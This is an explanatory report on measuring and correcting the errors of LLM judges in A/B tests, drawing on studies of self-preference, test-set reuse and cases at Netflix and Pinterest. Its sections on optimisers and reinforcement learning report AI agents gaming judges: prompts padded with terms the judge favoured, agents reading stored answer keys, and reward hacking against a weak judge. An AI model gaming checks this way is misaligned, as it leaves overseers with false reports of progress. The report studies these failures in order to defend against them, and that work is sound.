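Stuhlmann and colleagues built a retrieval system for the kind of question the documentation assistant gets, such as what a setting's default value is in a particular release. Manuals for successive releases are nearly identical, so an ordinary search step returns passages from the wrong release. The researchers tested five systems, each with the same four language models, and had GPT-5.4 mark every answer right or wrong against a reference answer.

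To check the judge, they marked 306 of the 17,377 answers about software by hand, without seeing the judge's verdict or the system's name. They grouped the answers using a second automatic metric, a small model that tests whether the answer and the reference imply each other, and chose more answers from the groups where they expected errors.

| Judge's verdict | Second metric | Answers | Checked by hand | Judge wrong |
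|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Accepts | 5,283 | 63 | 0 |
| Accepts | Rejects | 4,521 | 166 | 9 |
| Rejects | Accepts | 405 | 38 | 22 |
| Rejects | Rejects | 7,168 | 39 | 1 |

Weighted by group size, 2.5% of the judge's acceptances and 5.5% of its rejections were wrong. That gives a sensitivity of about 0.96, a specificity of about 0.97 and a J of about 0.93, much better than anything in Fiedler's study. The tasks differ, but the reference answer surely helped, since Fiedler's judges had to solve the problem themselves.

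Even this judge's error rate differed between systems. All nine wrong acceptances were among the 30 accepted answers checked from TG-RAG, a rival system that organises documents by date. Stuhlmann and colleagues found none among the 144 from the two versions of their own system. The 30% rate for TG-RAG is imprecise, with an interval of roughly 17% to 48%. It is probably too high, because the sample over-represents answers on which the two metrics disagreed, but it is still far from zero.

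This doesn't weaken the main claim, because the judge scored TG-RAG too high, so the new system's true lead over it is probably larger than reported. The two versions of the new system differ only in whether the index stores the changes between releases, which makes them the closest thing in the study to an ordinary A/B comparison. The judge scored the version that stores the changes 5.4 to 7.9 points higher, and nothing in the audit casts doubt on that result.

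The judge's overall error rate of 2.5% does not show whether it ranked the rivals correctly. With GPT-5.4-mini writing the answers, the judge accepted 52.1% of TG-RAG's answers and 40.5% of plain retrieval's. If 30% of TG-RAG's acceptances were wrong, its rate would fall to about 36% and the order would reverse, unless the judge had also wrongly rejected many of its answers.

The audit has limits. Stuhlmann and colleagues did the marking themselves, and someone who knows the systems may recognise which one produced an unlabelled answer. A language model wrote the reference answers, and two annotators who checked 120 of them found two wrong and two partly wrong.

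The documentation team could borrow the sampling method. All nine of the judge's wrong acceptances and most of its wrong rejections were in the groups where it disagreed with a second metric that takes little compute. An expert who labels more answers from those groups finds the judge's errors sooner, but the team would then need to weight the groups back to their true sizes.

### Which changes make the judge's errors unequal

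These studies had different causes of trouble, and a team can often tell in advance which one its change is likely to bring.

A change can alter how much the judge sees. Removing the answer letter may have hurt only one of Fiedler's two models. In the documentation example, a judge that checks answers against the retrieved passages would get five passages for the old version and ten for the new one, so it would catch different mistakes in each. Giving the judge the same correct manual page for both versions avoids this.

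Length is the easiest property to measure. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight current models answered 620 questions from practising physicians and then ranked all eight answers to each question. When the same judge ranked answers to the same question, an answer twice as long placed 1.31 positions higher, after adjusting for which model wrote it. The physicians' own review is incomplete, so it is not known how much of this difference reflects better answers. A team should record the average length of both versions' answers. If the judge prefers one version and the lengths differ greatly, the team should treat the gain as unconfirmed until the expert has reviewed the answers.

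### When the new model comes from the judge's family

Researchers have studied self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers, more than any other source of unequal error. In the study by Ansari and colleagues, judges ranked their own answers an average of 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did, although no names were visible. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers 2.94 places higher, and Qwen 3.8 27B 0.32 places higher. Counting both models of a family together gave nearly the same average, 1.27 places. Dropping the rubric made no real difference. These figures compare the judges with each other rather than with the truth, because the physicians' verdicts are missing.

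In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four older open-weight families judge each other's answers, but never their own. An answer received 3.4 to 8.4 points more support from a judge of the same family than from the others. On a subset with blind human verdicts, the effect was unchanged after adjusting for the humans' preference. Judges found text from their own family easier to predict, and adjusting for this familiarity shrank the estimated family effect by 61%.

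Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used programming tasks where software tests determine what is correct. GPT-5 judged 97% of test outcomes correctly. But it was about 20 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed when it had written the program itself as when an unrelated model had. On a benchmark of simple writing instructions, this ratio was 1.5, which could have been due to chance. On medical conversations, where they had to use a panel of five judges as the standard, self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points. In the instruction tests, using a panel of judges reduced the bias but did not remove it.

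This may not all be favouritism, because a model's own failures tend to be on questions it finds hard, and it judges answers to those questions badly whoever wrote them. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The judge was often just as likely to prefer the substitute. This effect accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference in the earlier experiments they repeated, and only about half of the examples stayed statistically significant. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) subtracted human scores from judges' scores for three families of models and found no family preference.

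Why a judge overrates a related model hardly matters for an A/B comparison. Suppose the documentation team's judge and its new model come from the same family and misread the same passages of the manual. The new model then fails on exactly the questions where the judge can't detect a failure, while the old model fails on questions the judge can check. The judge's specificity is lower for the new version, so the judged gain is too large, even if the judge has no preference for the new model's prose. Roytburg and colleagues correct the explanation for this error, but the team still has to measure it.

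Writing style seems to be part of the remaining effect. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed style by having ten models pick 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200 and then rate one another's selections. Self-preference disappeared once they adjusted for the quality of the selections and excluded two judges that put at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring scores. Telling a judge that a selection was "your own" rather than another model's, whether or not this was true, raised the score by about 0.4 on a seven-point scale. Ansari and colleagues found that showing model names slightly weakened self-preference, so the direction of the labels' effect isn't settled. A judge can score an answer without being told which version produced it, so the prompt should leave that out.

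A comparison at Bloomberg shows how these causes can combine. Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested two legal research systems on 117 queries. The newer one had better retrieval and used GPT-4 to write its summaries, while the older one used an open-source model. The team chose GPT-4o as the judge because its ratings followed human ratings most closely among six candidates, and they took the majority of ten judgments per query. Neither precaution rules out a preference for GPT-4's writing. Because the retrieval and the model both changed, a win for the newer system also wouldn't show which change caused it. A third version with the new retrieval and the old model would separate the two effects and give one comparison in which both systems write in the same style.

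A team can test its judge for bias toward its own model family with the regression from *Play Favorites* (2025), which predicts the judge's score from the human score and adds one term for the judge's own answers and another for answers by its family. If either term is clearly above zero, the judge scores those answers higher than the humans would. Choosing a judge from a different family from the models being compared is a sensible precaution, but Mistral Large met that condition in Fiedler's biology comparison and still picked the wrong winner.

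### Fresh labels or reused ones

Reusing the old version's labels is riskier when the team wants to detect a smaller gain. The documentation team's lenient judge has a J of 0.55, and the rewritten prompt brings the true rate to 83%. If the judge's sensitivity is 2 points higher on the new answers, the shared correction adds 0.83 × 0.02/0.55, or 3 points, to the estimated gain, which is as large as the improvement the team hopes to find.

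Checking that reuse is safe can take more expert labels than doing without it. To estimate a difference in sensitivity to within 2 points either way, the team would need about 900 expert-labelled good answers from each version, if it treats the two samples as independent, which means labelling more than 1,000 answers per version. Detecting the 3-point gain directly takes about 780 effective labels per version, as calculated earlier. A stable judge therefore saves labelling only if the team can rely on that stability for many later comparisons, as Fiedler proposes.

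Fiedler's study also shows that reusing labels gains little when the team has not yet collected them. Using the same number of labels across both models made the interval in biology narrower, about 18 points wide instead of 22 to 30. In mathematics the interval was somewhat wider, at 14 points instead of 10 to 13, but it was correctly located.

A team saves more labelling by keeping the expert's verdicts on individual answers than by keeping error rates. Suppose the expert has labelled the current version's stored answers to 100 randomly chosen questions. Those verdicts stay valid, so for a new version she has to label only its answers to the same 100 questions, and the team can apply PPI++ to the paired differences. If the team adopts the new version, its labels become the baseline for the next comparison. Each round then takes 100 new labels, or a little over three hours at two minutes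 an answer. This works only if the engineers don't read the labelled failures and repair them one by one. Otherwise the sampled questions would improve more than the rest and no longer be representative.

A hundred expert labels are too few to tell whether a 3-point gain is real, and the team may not be able to collect new ones for every edit. New labels matter most when the model changes, especially to one from the judge's family, because a new model changes style, length and the kinds of mistakes at once. Retrieving ten passages instead of five is the next priority. When a small wording change leaves the answers similar in length and style, the judge's old error rates are a reasonable guide for assessing a large gain but not a small one.

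## Reports from use over many rounds of improvement

If the documentation team tests a new prompt or retrieval setting every two weeks, it will make about 25 decisions in a year using the same 200 questions and the same judge. Some of the changes it adopts will have scored well by chance on these questions, and others because the judge overrates them. New questions will reveal the changes that scored well by chance, but the team also needs new expert labels to find the overrated ones, because the judge makes the same mistakes on new questions.

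### False gains and inflated gains

Suppose the team tests twenty changes that make no difference. If each test has a 5% chance of showing a false gain, the chance of at least one false gain is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. In a two-sided test at the 5% level, half the false positives are losses, so the chance of at least one false gain across the twenty tests is 40%. The same arithmetic applies to comparing many versions at once, but the problem is easier to miss when the tests are spread over a year.

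Real gains also look larger than they are, because the team adopts a change only when its measured gain is large. In the running example, with five runs on 200 questions, the standard error of the difference was 1.7 points, so a measured gain must be at least 3.4 points to be significant. A change that truly adds 1 point passes this test about 8% of the time, and when it does, its measured gain averages 4.2 points. Five such changes, if adopted, would appear to add 21 points in total but would actually add 5. The exaggeration is much smaller for large effects: a true gain of 5 points passes 82% of the time, with an average measured gain of 5.5.

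Stopping as soon as the difference is significant also raises the false-positive rate. If the team adds test cases in five equal batches and checks after each one, the rate rises from 5% to about 14%.

### Protecting the test set

Cynthia Dwork, Vitaly Feldman and colleagues (2015) studied how to reuse test data safely in *The reusable holdout*. To show the danger of reuse, they created artificial data with 10,000 random attributes and labels assigned by coin toss, so no classifier could truly beat 50% accuracy. An analyst selected attributes that correlated with the labels in the same direction on both a training set and a holdout set of 10,000 examples each. A classifier built from 500 of these attributes appeared to be 63% accurate on the holdout set because the analyst had used that set to choose them.

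Their remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which the analyst queries instead of using the holdout set directly. For each question, it computes the answer on both the training set and the holdout set. If the two answers differ by less than a threshold plus some random noise, it returns the training answer, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout set. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout answer with noise added and deducts one unit from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the analyst needs a new holdout set. The noise limits how much any single example can influence the answers, so the analyst can't fit a model to the quirks of the holdout set. In the coin-toss experiment, the accuracy Thresholdout reported stayed close to 50%.

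The method needs far more data than most teams have. Measured on two separate sets of 200 questions, the same change would typically give results 2.4 points apart by chance. A threshold wide enough to ignore such gaps would be about 5 points, and most prompt edits gain less than that. The documentation team can still apply the principle, which is to learn as little as possible from the protected data:

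- It writes a second set of questions and seals it. Nobody reads the answers to these questions or uses them to choose between changes. The team generates and stores the original version's answers at the start, since the supplier may later withdraw the model.
- It fixes the rule for adopting a change before it sees any results, including the number of runs, the test and the smallest gain worth having.
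- Every few months, it compares the current version with the original one on the sealed questions. This measures the total improvement directly, so the team doesn't have to add up a series of inflated gains. Four such comparisons a year would use up the set much more slowly than 25.

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a similar system for improving prompts automatically, mostly for reviewing contracts. The system splits each larger test set once, shows the optimiser only the training part, and takes only the pass rate from the held-out part. On the largest set, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases, which Wahi considers good evidence that the improvement was general. But the held-out rise is a net gain of only two cases, which chance could easily produce. The system also keeps any change that doesn't lower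 the training pass rate, so it keeps a useless change at least half the time. This rule prevents large losses (it reversed one change that had cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%), but it's too weak to establish a gain.

### When an optimiser works from the judge's scores

The judge's accuracy matters more when software writes the changes. The DSPy framework treats prompt text as something to optimise. According to *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), DSPy's optimisers search for the prompts that score highest on a development set. One optimiser, GEPA, gives a language model the current instructions and some failed examples, with their scores and written feedback, and asks it for better instructions. Lail notes that teams use LLM judges to supply these scores.

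An optimiser can try as many prompts in an afternoon as the documentation team would write in a year. If it scores twenty equally good prompts once each on the 200 questions, the highest-scoring one will, by luck, look about 4.4 points better than the average of the twenty. Testing that prompt on a new set of questions would reveal this.

The judge's own errors are harder to remove. Suppose the judge has a J of 0.6 and the candidate changes have true effects with a standard deviation of 1 point. Each change also alters the style of the answers, and the judge's errors in response to style typically move the judged rate by about 1 more point. The sampling noise is 1.7 points. If these effects are independent, normally distributed and centred on zero, a judged gain of 4 points consists on average of 0.3 points from real improvement, 0.9 from judge error and 2.8 from noise. On new questions the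 judged gain would shrink to about 1.2 points, with nearly three quarters of it still due to judge error.

Wahi reports a case of this. A judge checked whether an agent's explanation of a contract defect matched the human reviewer's. The optimiser rewrote the agent's prompt so that every explanation began with a stock passage full of terms the judge favoured, and the pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. Wahi states that the agent identified defects no more precisely than before, but gives no figures for this.

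Other failures came from the software around the judge. In one run, the optimiser replaced a judge's rubric with a placeholder. The judge's output became unreadable, and the program silently recorded a score of 3 out of 5 for everything. Since 3 was closer to the human average than the judge's real scores had been, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system adopted the broken prompt. In another run, agents found stored answer keys on the computer and passed all 47 cases, although the same agent passed only 68.1% without access to the files. The cheating was discovered because one case was faulty and no honest answer could pass it. Wahi now puts such a case in each test set, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation.

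Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured exploitation of a judge more carefully, though they trained the model itself instead of editing its prompt. They rewarded a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for medical and scientific answers that a judge rated as meeting a rubric. The judge was GPT-4o-mini in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. Three frontier models from different companies then checked the same answers against the same rubrics.

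When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, its scores kept rising while the panel's levelled off. At regular intervals, Mahmoud and colleagues measured the share of the judge's newly accepted rubric items that all three panel members rejected. This share grew from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. When GPT-OSS-120B was the judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end.

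The panel's members agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other, but the panel isn't a substitute for experts. Its verdicts also depended on the rubric. Even when the model had been trained with the stronger judge, grading models that used the rubric preferred its answers, while those that didn't use it preferred the original model's. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate and less concise. A documentation rubric that rewards mentioning every relevant setting could have the same effect, even with a better judge.

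The most common judging error, at 33% of the 53,447 cases, was accepting an item that required two things when the answer contained only one. Splitting such items in two is an easy precaution.

A judge can also overlook better outputs. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) tested eight rounds of regeneration guided by judge feedback on 748 tables with known correct transcriptions. Later rounds produced better transcriptions, but the judge failed to pick them out.

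### Acting on the judge's complaints

GEPA and similar methods pass on the judge's written feedback as well as its scores, so the judge's mistaken criticisms can do damage even if nobody uses the scores to select versions. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) tested this in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* by having a model revise its answers after reading a judge's report. A program or an answer key scored the revisions, so the judge's errors couldn't affect the scoring.

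The experiments used three benchmarks. IFEval contains instructions with constraints that a program can check, such as a length limit. HaluEval QA has questions with supporting facts, and GSM8K has arithmetic word problems. A "blind" judge saw the answer without the instructions on IFEval, the question and answer without the facts on HaluEval, and the solution without the problem on GSM8K. An "informed" judge saw the missing material too. For comparison, some answers were sent back with only an instruction to revise, and others with a correct report from the checking program.

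| After one round of revision | IFEval, constraints met | HaluEval QA, correct answers | GSM8K, correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Blind judge's report | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Informed judge's report | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Instruction to revise only | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Correct report | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On IFEval, the models fixed 90 constraints and broke 331 when they revised using the blind judge's report. With only an instruction to revise, they fixed 98 and broke 56. The report therefore led to a similar number of fixes but about six times as many broken constraints. In 185 of the 331 cases, the judge had flagged a constraint that the answer already met. The rest were side effects of other edits.

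Over three rounds on a subset of 300 answers, the share of constraints met fell from 85.1% to 73.1%, then 70.6%, then 68.3%. With the informed judge, the share rose by 4.8 points in the first round, 2.5 in the second and 0.2 in the third.

Hiding the whole instruction from a judge is an extreme test. When Kumar and colleagues showed the judge the user's request but hid the constraints, as if they were in a system prompt, one round still lowered the score by 8 points. HaluEval is closest to the documentation assistant, because the judge lacked only the source material. The loss there was 3.7 points, about the same as the loss from an instruction to revise with no report. A different judge model, Claude Haiku 4.5, also caused losses on all three benchmarks when blind, though the loss on GSM8K could have been chance. When informed, it produced clear gains on all three, including 15.7 points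 on HaluEval. Blind feedback therefore lowered scores more consistently than informed feedback raised them.

These experiments revised individual answers and kept every revision. A prompt optimiser tests each new prompt before adopting it, which should filter out some of the damage. But if the same blind judge does the testing, it may approve prompts written in response to its own mistaken criticism. This is another reason for the documentation team to show its judge the correct manual page.

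### Replacing the judge

Over a year or more, the supplier may withdraw the judge's model, or the team may want a better one. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* tested upgrading to larger models in the Qwen3 family, from 1.7 billion parameters to 4, 14 and 32 billion, and upgrading through four successive releases of MiniMax, from M2 to M2.7. The table shows each judge's accuracy against the dataset's labels and the best judge on each dataset, which could come from outside these two families.

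| Dataset | Examples | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 32B | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, deliberately misleading pairs | 419 | 46.3% | 67.8% | GLM-5.1, 90.0% |
| PandaLM, general pairs | 894 | 77.9% | 76.9% | MiniMax-M2.7, 85.7% |
| Chatbot Arena, pairs with user votes | 1,997 | 62.5% | 68.8% | mimo-v2-pro, 74.2% |
| Judge's Verdict, technical answers graded singly | 200 | 59.5% | 53.0% | GLM-5.1, 68.0% |

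The study ran 18 tests, comparing each model with the next on the three datasets of pairs. After a correction for multiple comparisons, the only significant gains came from the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters in the Qwen models, on LLMBar and Chatbot Arena. No step between MiniMax releases changed accuracy by more than 2.2 points on these datasets, and none was significant even without the correction. The Qwen gains have little practical importance, because these small models are far weaker than a judge a team would choose today. The MiniMax result is more useful, because it shows that a newer release isn't necessarily a better judge.

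Switching judges can move the baseline even if both are similarly accurate. When 80% of answers are good, the lenient judge from the first section accepts 84% of all answers and the strict one accepts 70%. A team that switched from the lenient judge to the strict one between measurements would see its baseline fall by 14 points with no change to the assistant.

The team can avoid this if it has kept its old answers, verdicts and labels:

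1. Choose the new judge on the validation set, not the calibration sample, and freeze it.
2. Score the stored answers of the current version, including those in the calibration sample, with the new judge. If the old judge's verdicts on them are incomplete, fill the gaps before the supplier withdraws it.
3. Estimate the new judge's sensitivity and specificity from the existing expert labels. These labels describe the answers, so they remain valid when the judge changes.
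4. Compute the corrected baseline with each judge. In the example, plain PPI subtracts 4 points from the old judge's 84% and adds 10 to the new judge's 70%, giving 80% both times. In practice the two corrected figures will differ somewhat by chance. A large gap points to a mistake, such as a missing answer or a changed rubric.
5. Record the restated baseline with the name of the new judge, and score both versions with that judge in every later comparison.

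The team should also count verdicts that its program can't read, and never replace them with a default. In one experiment in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, two judges debated each pair, and the program recorded an unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A. Some debates appeared to raise accuracy by about 30 points. But the program hadn't logged the failures, so there was no way to tell how much of the rise came from the debate.

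### When new labels are due

Replacing the judge need not take any new labels, but changes to the answers usually do. The previous section recommended new labels for a change of model and for a large change to retrieval. A team that works in many rounds needs them on three further occasions:

- After an optimiser has rewritten the prompt using the judge's scores. The optimiser may have found errors that were rare in the old answers.
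- When customers start asking different questions, for example after a major product release.
- When the rubric or the product changes what counts as a good answer. In this case the expert also has to review the old labels.

Small edits can add up, so the team should also check on a schedule. The expert can read a random sample of answers that the judge accepted, which takes little of the expert's time and is where answers that exploit the judge's errors would appear. In the original calibration sample, 8 of the 84 accepted answers were bad. If the assistant really improves, this share should fall. A rise to 20 in 100 would be just large enough to distinguish from chance, and would mean that the judge's old error rates no longer apply.

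The team at Netflix uses a more formal rule to decide when to retune a judge that checks short explanations of why Netflix recommends a film or series. Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026) report in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* that at least three people rate each of about 300 explanations a week. The team scores the judge and each rater against the majority verdict. If the judge falls more than two standard deviations below the average rater on any measure, the team retunes it, and a person reviews the new rubric before release.

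This rule allows for weeks in which the explanations are hard to rate, but it also becomes lax when the raters disagree. If three raters have specificities of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.75, the limit is 0.65, so a judge could miss a third of the bad explanations without triggering an alert. Adding a fixed minimum to the relative one would prevent that. The rule never triggered during the five weeks that Kong and colleagues report. However, the weekly reading found problems that did not show up in the agreement figures, such as comparisons between stand-up comedians from very different cultures. The writers revise the guidelines when such a problem recurs.

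### Netflix and Pinterest

To build this judge, Netflix started with about 900 labelled explanations, 54% of them failures. The team tuned a separate judge for each of three criteria, using the raters' reasons as well as their verdicts, and gave specificity three times the weight of sensitivity because a bad explanation does more harm than a missing one. The judge blocks bad explanations and returns feedback on what to fix, and the generator can retry up to three times. More than 75% of explanations eventually pass.

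Retries give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If it catches 90% of bad drafts and the generator writes four bad drafts in a row, the judge passes at least one of them 34% of the time, assuming independent errors. Kong and colleagues could measure this because their weekly sample includes explanations that passed after revision, but they don't report the result.

Another Netflix team built a judge for show synopses. According to sysdesign-wiki's *Evaluating Netflix Show Synopses with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a third-party summary of an April 2026 Netflix post, the company's writers went through eight rounds of about 50 synopses each to settle how to apply the rubric. The judge then agreed with the writers at least 85% of the time. Readers can infer little about the judge's error rates from this figure without knowing what share of the synopses were good.

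Pinterest's report comes closest to addressing the choice between versions. In *LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest*, Wang, Whitworth and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on about 2.6 million human labels to rate how well search results match a query, on a scale from 1 to 5. Unlike the documentation team's prompted judge, this model is a classifier trained for the task. Its ratings matched human ones exactly in 73.7% of cases and were within one point in 91.7%. Pinterest uses it to measure search relevance in live experiments.

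The smallest difference in relevance these experiments could detect fell from 1.3–1.5% before the change to 0.25% or less afterwards. Most of the gain came from better sampling. Automatic labels were cheap enough for Pinterest to raise the number of queries from 2,000 to 5,000 and to sample separately from many groups of similar queries, which cut the standard deviation by two thirds. Together these two steps make an experiment almost five times as sensitive.

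The judge model's errors matter more when the detectable difference is smaller. Pinterest's relevance score can't exceed 1, so a change of 0.25% is at most 0.0025. The judge's average error on the score was 0.005 for searches in the United States and about 0.02 in France and Germany. An error that is the same in both arms of an experiment cancels out, but if a change to the search system altered the American error by half, the experiment would show a difference as large as the smallest one it can detect. Wang and colleagues found that errors in paired differences were centred close to zero. But they say in a footnote that Pinterest still uses human labels to evaluate changes to the ranking model, to avoid possible bias, even though the judge was trained on 2.6 million labels. Changes to the ranking model are the kind most likely to make the judge's error differ between the two arms.

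*Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Pinterest system that uses a cheaper substitute for LLM labels to track how often users see certain kinds of content. The system covers about 100 live experiments a day. Because its reference is the LLM's labels rather than human labels, agreement with them can't reveal the LLM's own mistakes.

### Judge scores and live experiments

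Kong and colleagues ran a five-week live experiment with tens of millions of Netflix members. Members who saw the explanations watched 0.2% more titles that were new to them and had 0.3% more sessions in which they found something to play. Both differences were statistically significant. But the control group saw no explanations, so the experiment tested the explanations, not the judge. A third group that saw explanations the judge hadn't checked would have shown what the judge contributed.

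Netflix compared the judge's scores for synopses with viewing behaviour. sysdesign-wiki reports that higher scores were correlated with more people starting a show and fewer abandoning it soon afterwards, and that Netflix calls this evidence observational. The correlation may arise because popular shows get more careful synopses.

*Improving Pinterest Search Relevance Using Large Language Models* (2024) reports that a new relevance model raised the relevance of search results by 2.18% according to human raters, and that users also completed more searches successfully in a live experiment. This was a single change, rated by people rather than an LLM judge. *Do LLM-judges Align with Human Relevance in Cranfield-style Recommender Evaluation?* (2025) compares an LLM judge's ranking of a set of film recommendation systems with a ranking based on human judgments. The two rankings agreed well, with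 a Kendall's tau of 0.87 (about 6% of pairs in a different order, if there were no ties), but the comparison was offline.

None of these reports can show that a calibrated judge leads to better decisions, because none compares teams that used one with teams that made their choices another way, such as from a few hundred expert labels alone. Most of them describe systems that the writers' own employers built and kept. Companies have little reason to publish accounts of judges that misled them, and Wahi's catalogue of failures is a rare exception.

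A live experiment is also an imperfect check on a judge, because users and experts value different things. A customer may give a thumbs-up to a fluent answer that names the wrong setting, or a thumbs-down to a correct answer that says the product can't do what they want. If the live result contradicts the judge, the documentation team should have the expert read a sample of the answers before it decides which one is wrong.

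The team could learn more by recording the judged gain and the live result for every change it releases. However, it would normally release only changes that the judge favoured, so the record wouldn't show whether the judge had rejected good ones. The team could check for this by occasionally running a live experiment on a harmless change that the judge scored slightly lower.
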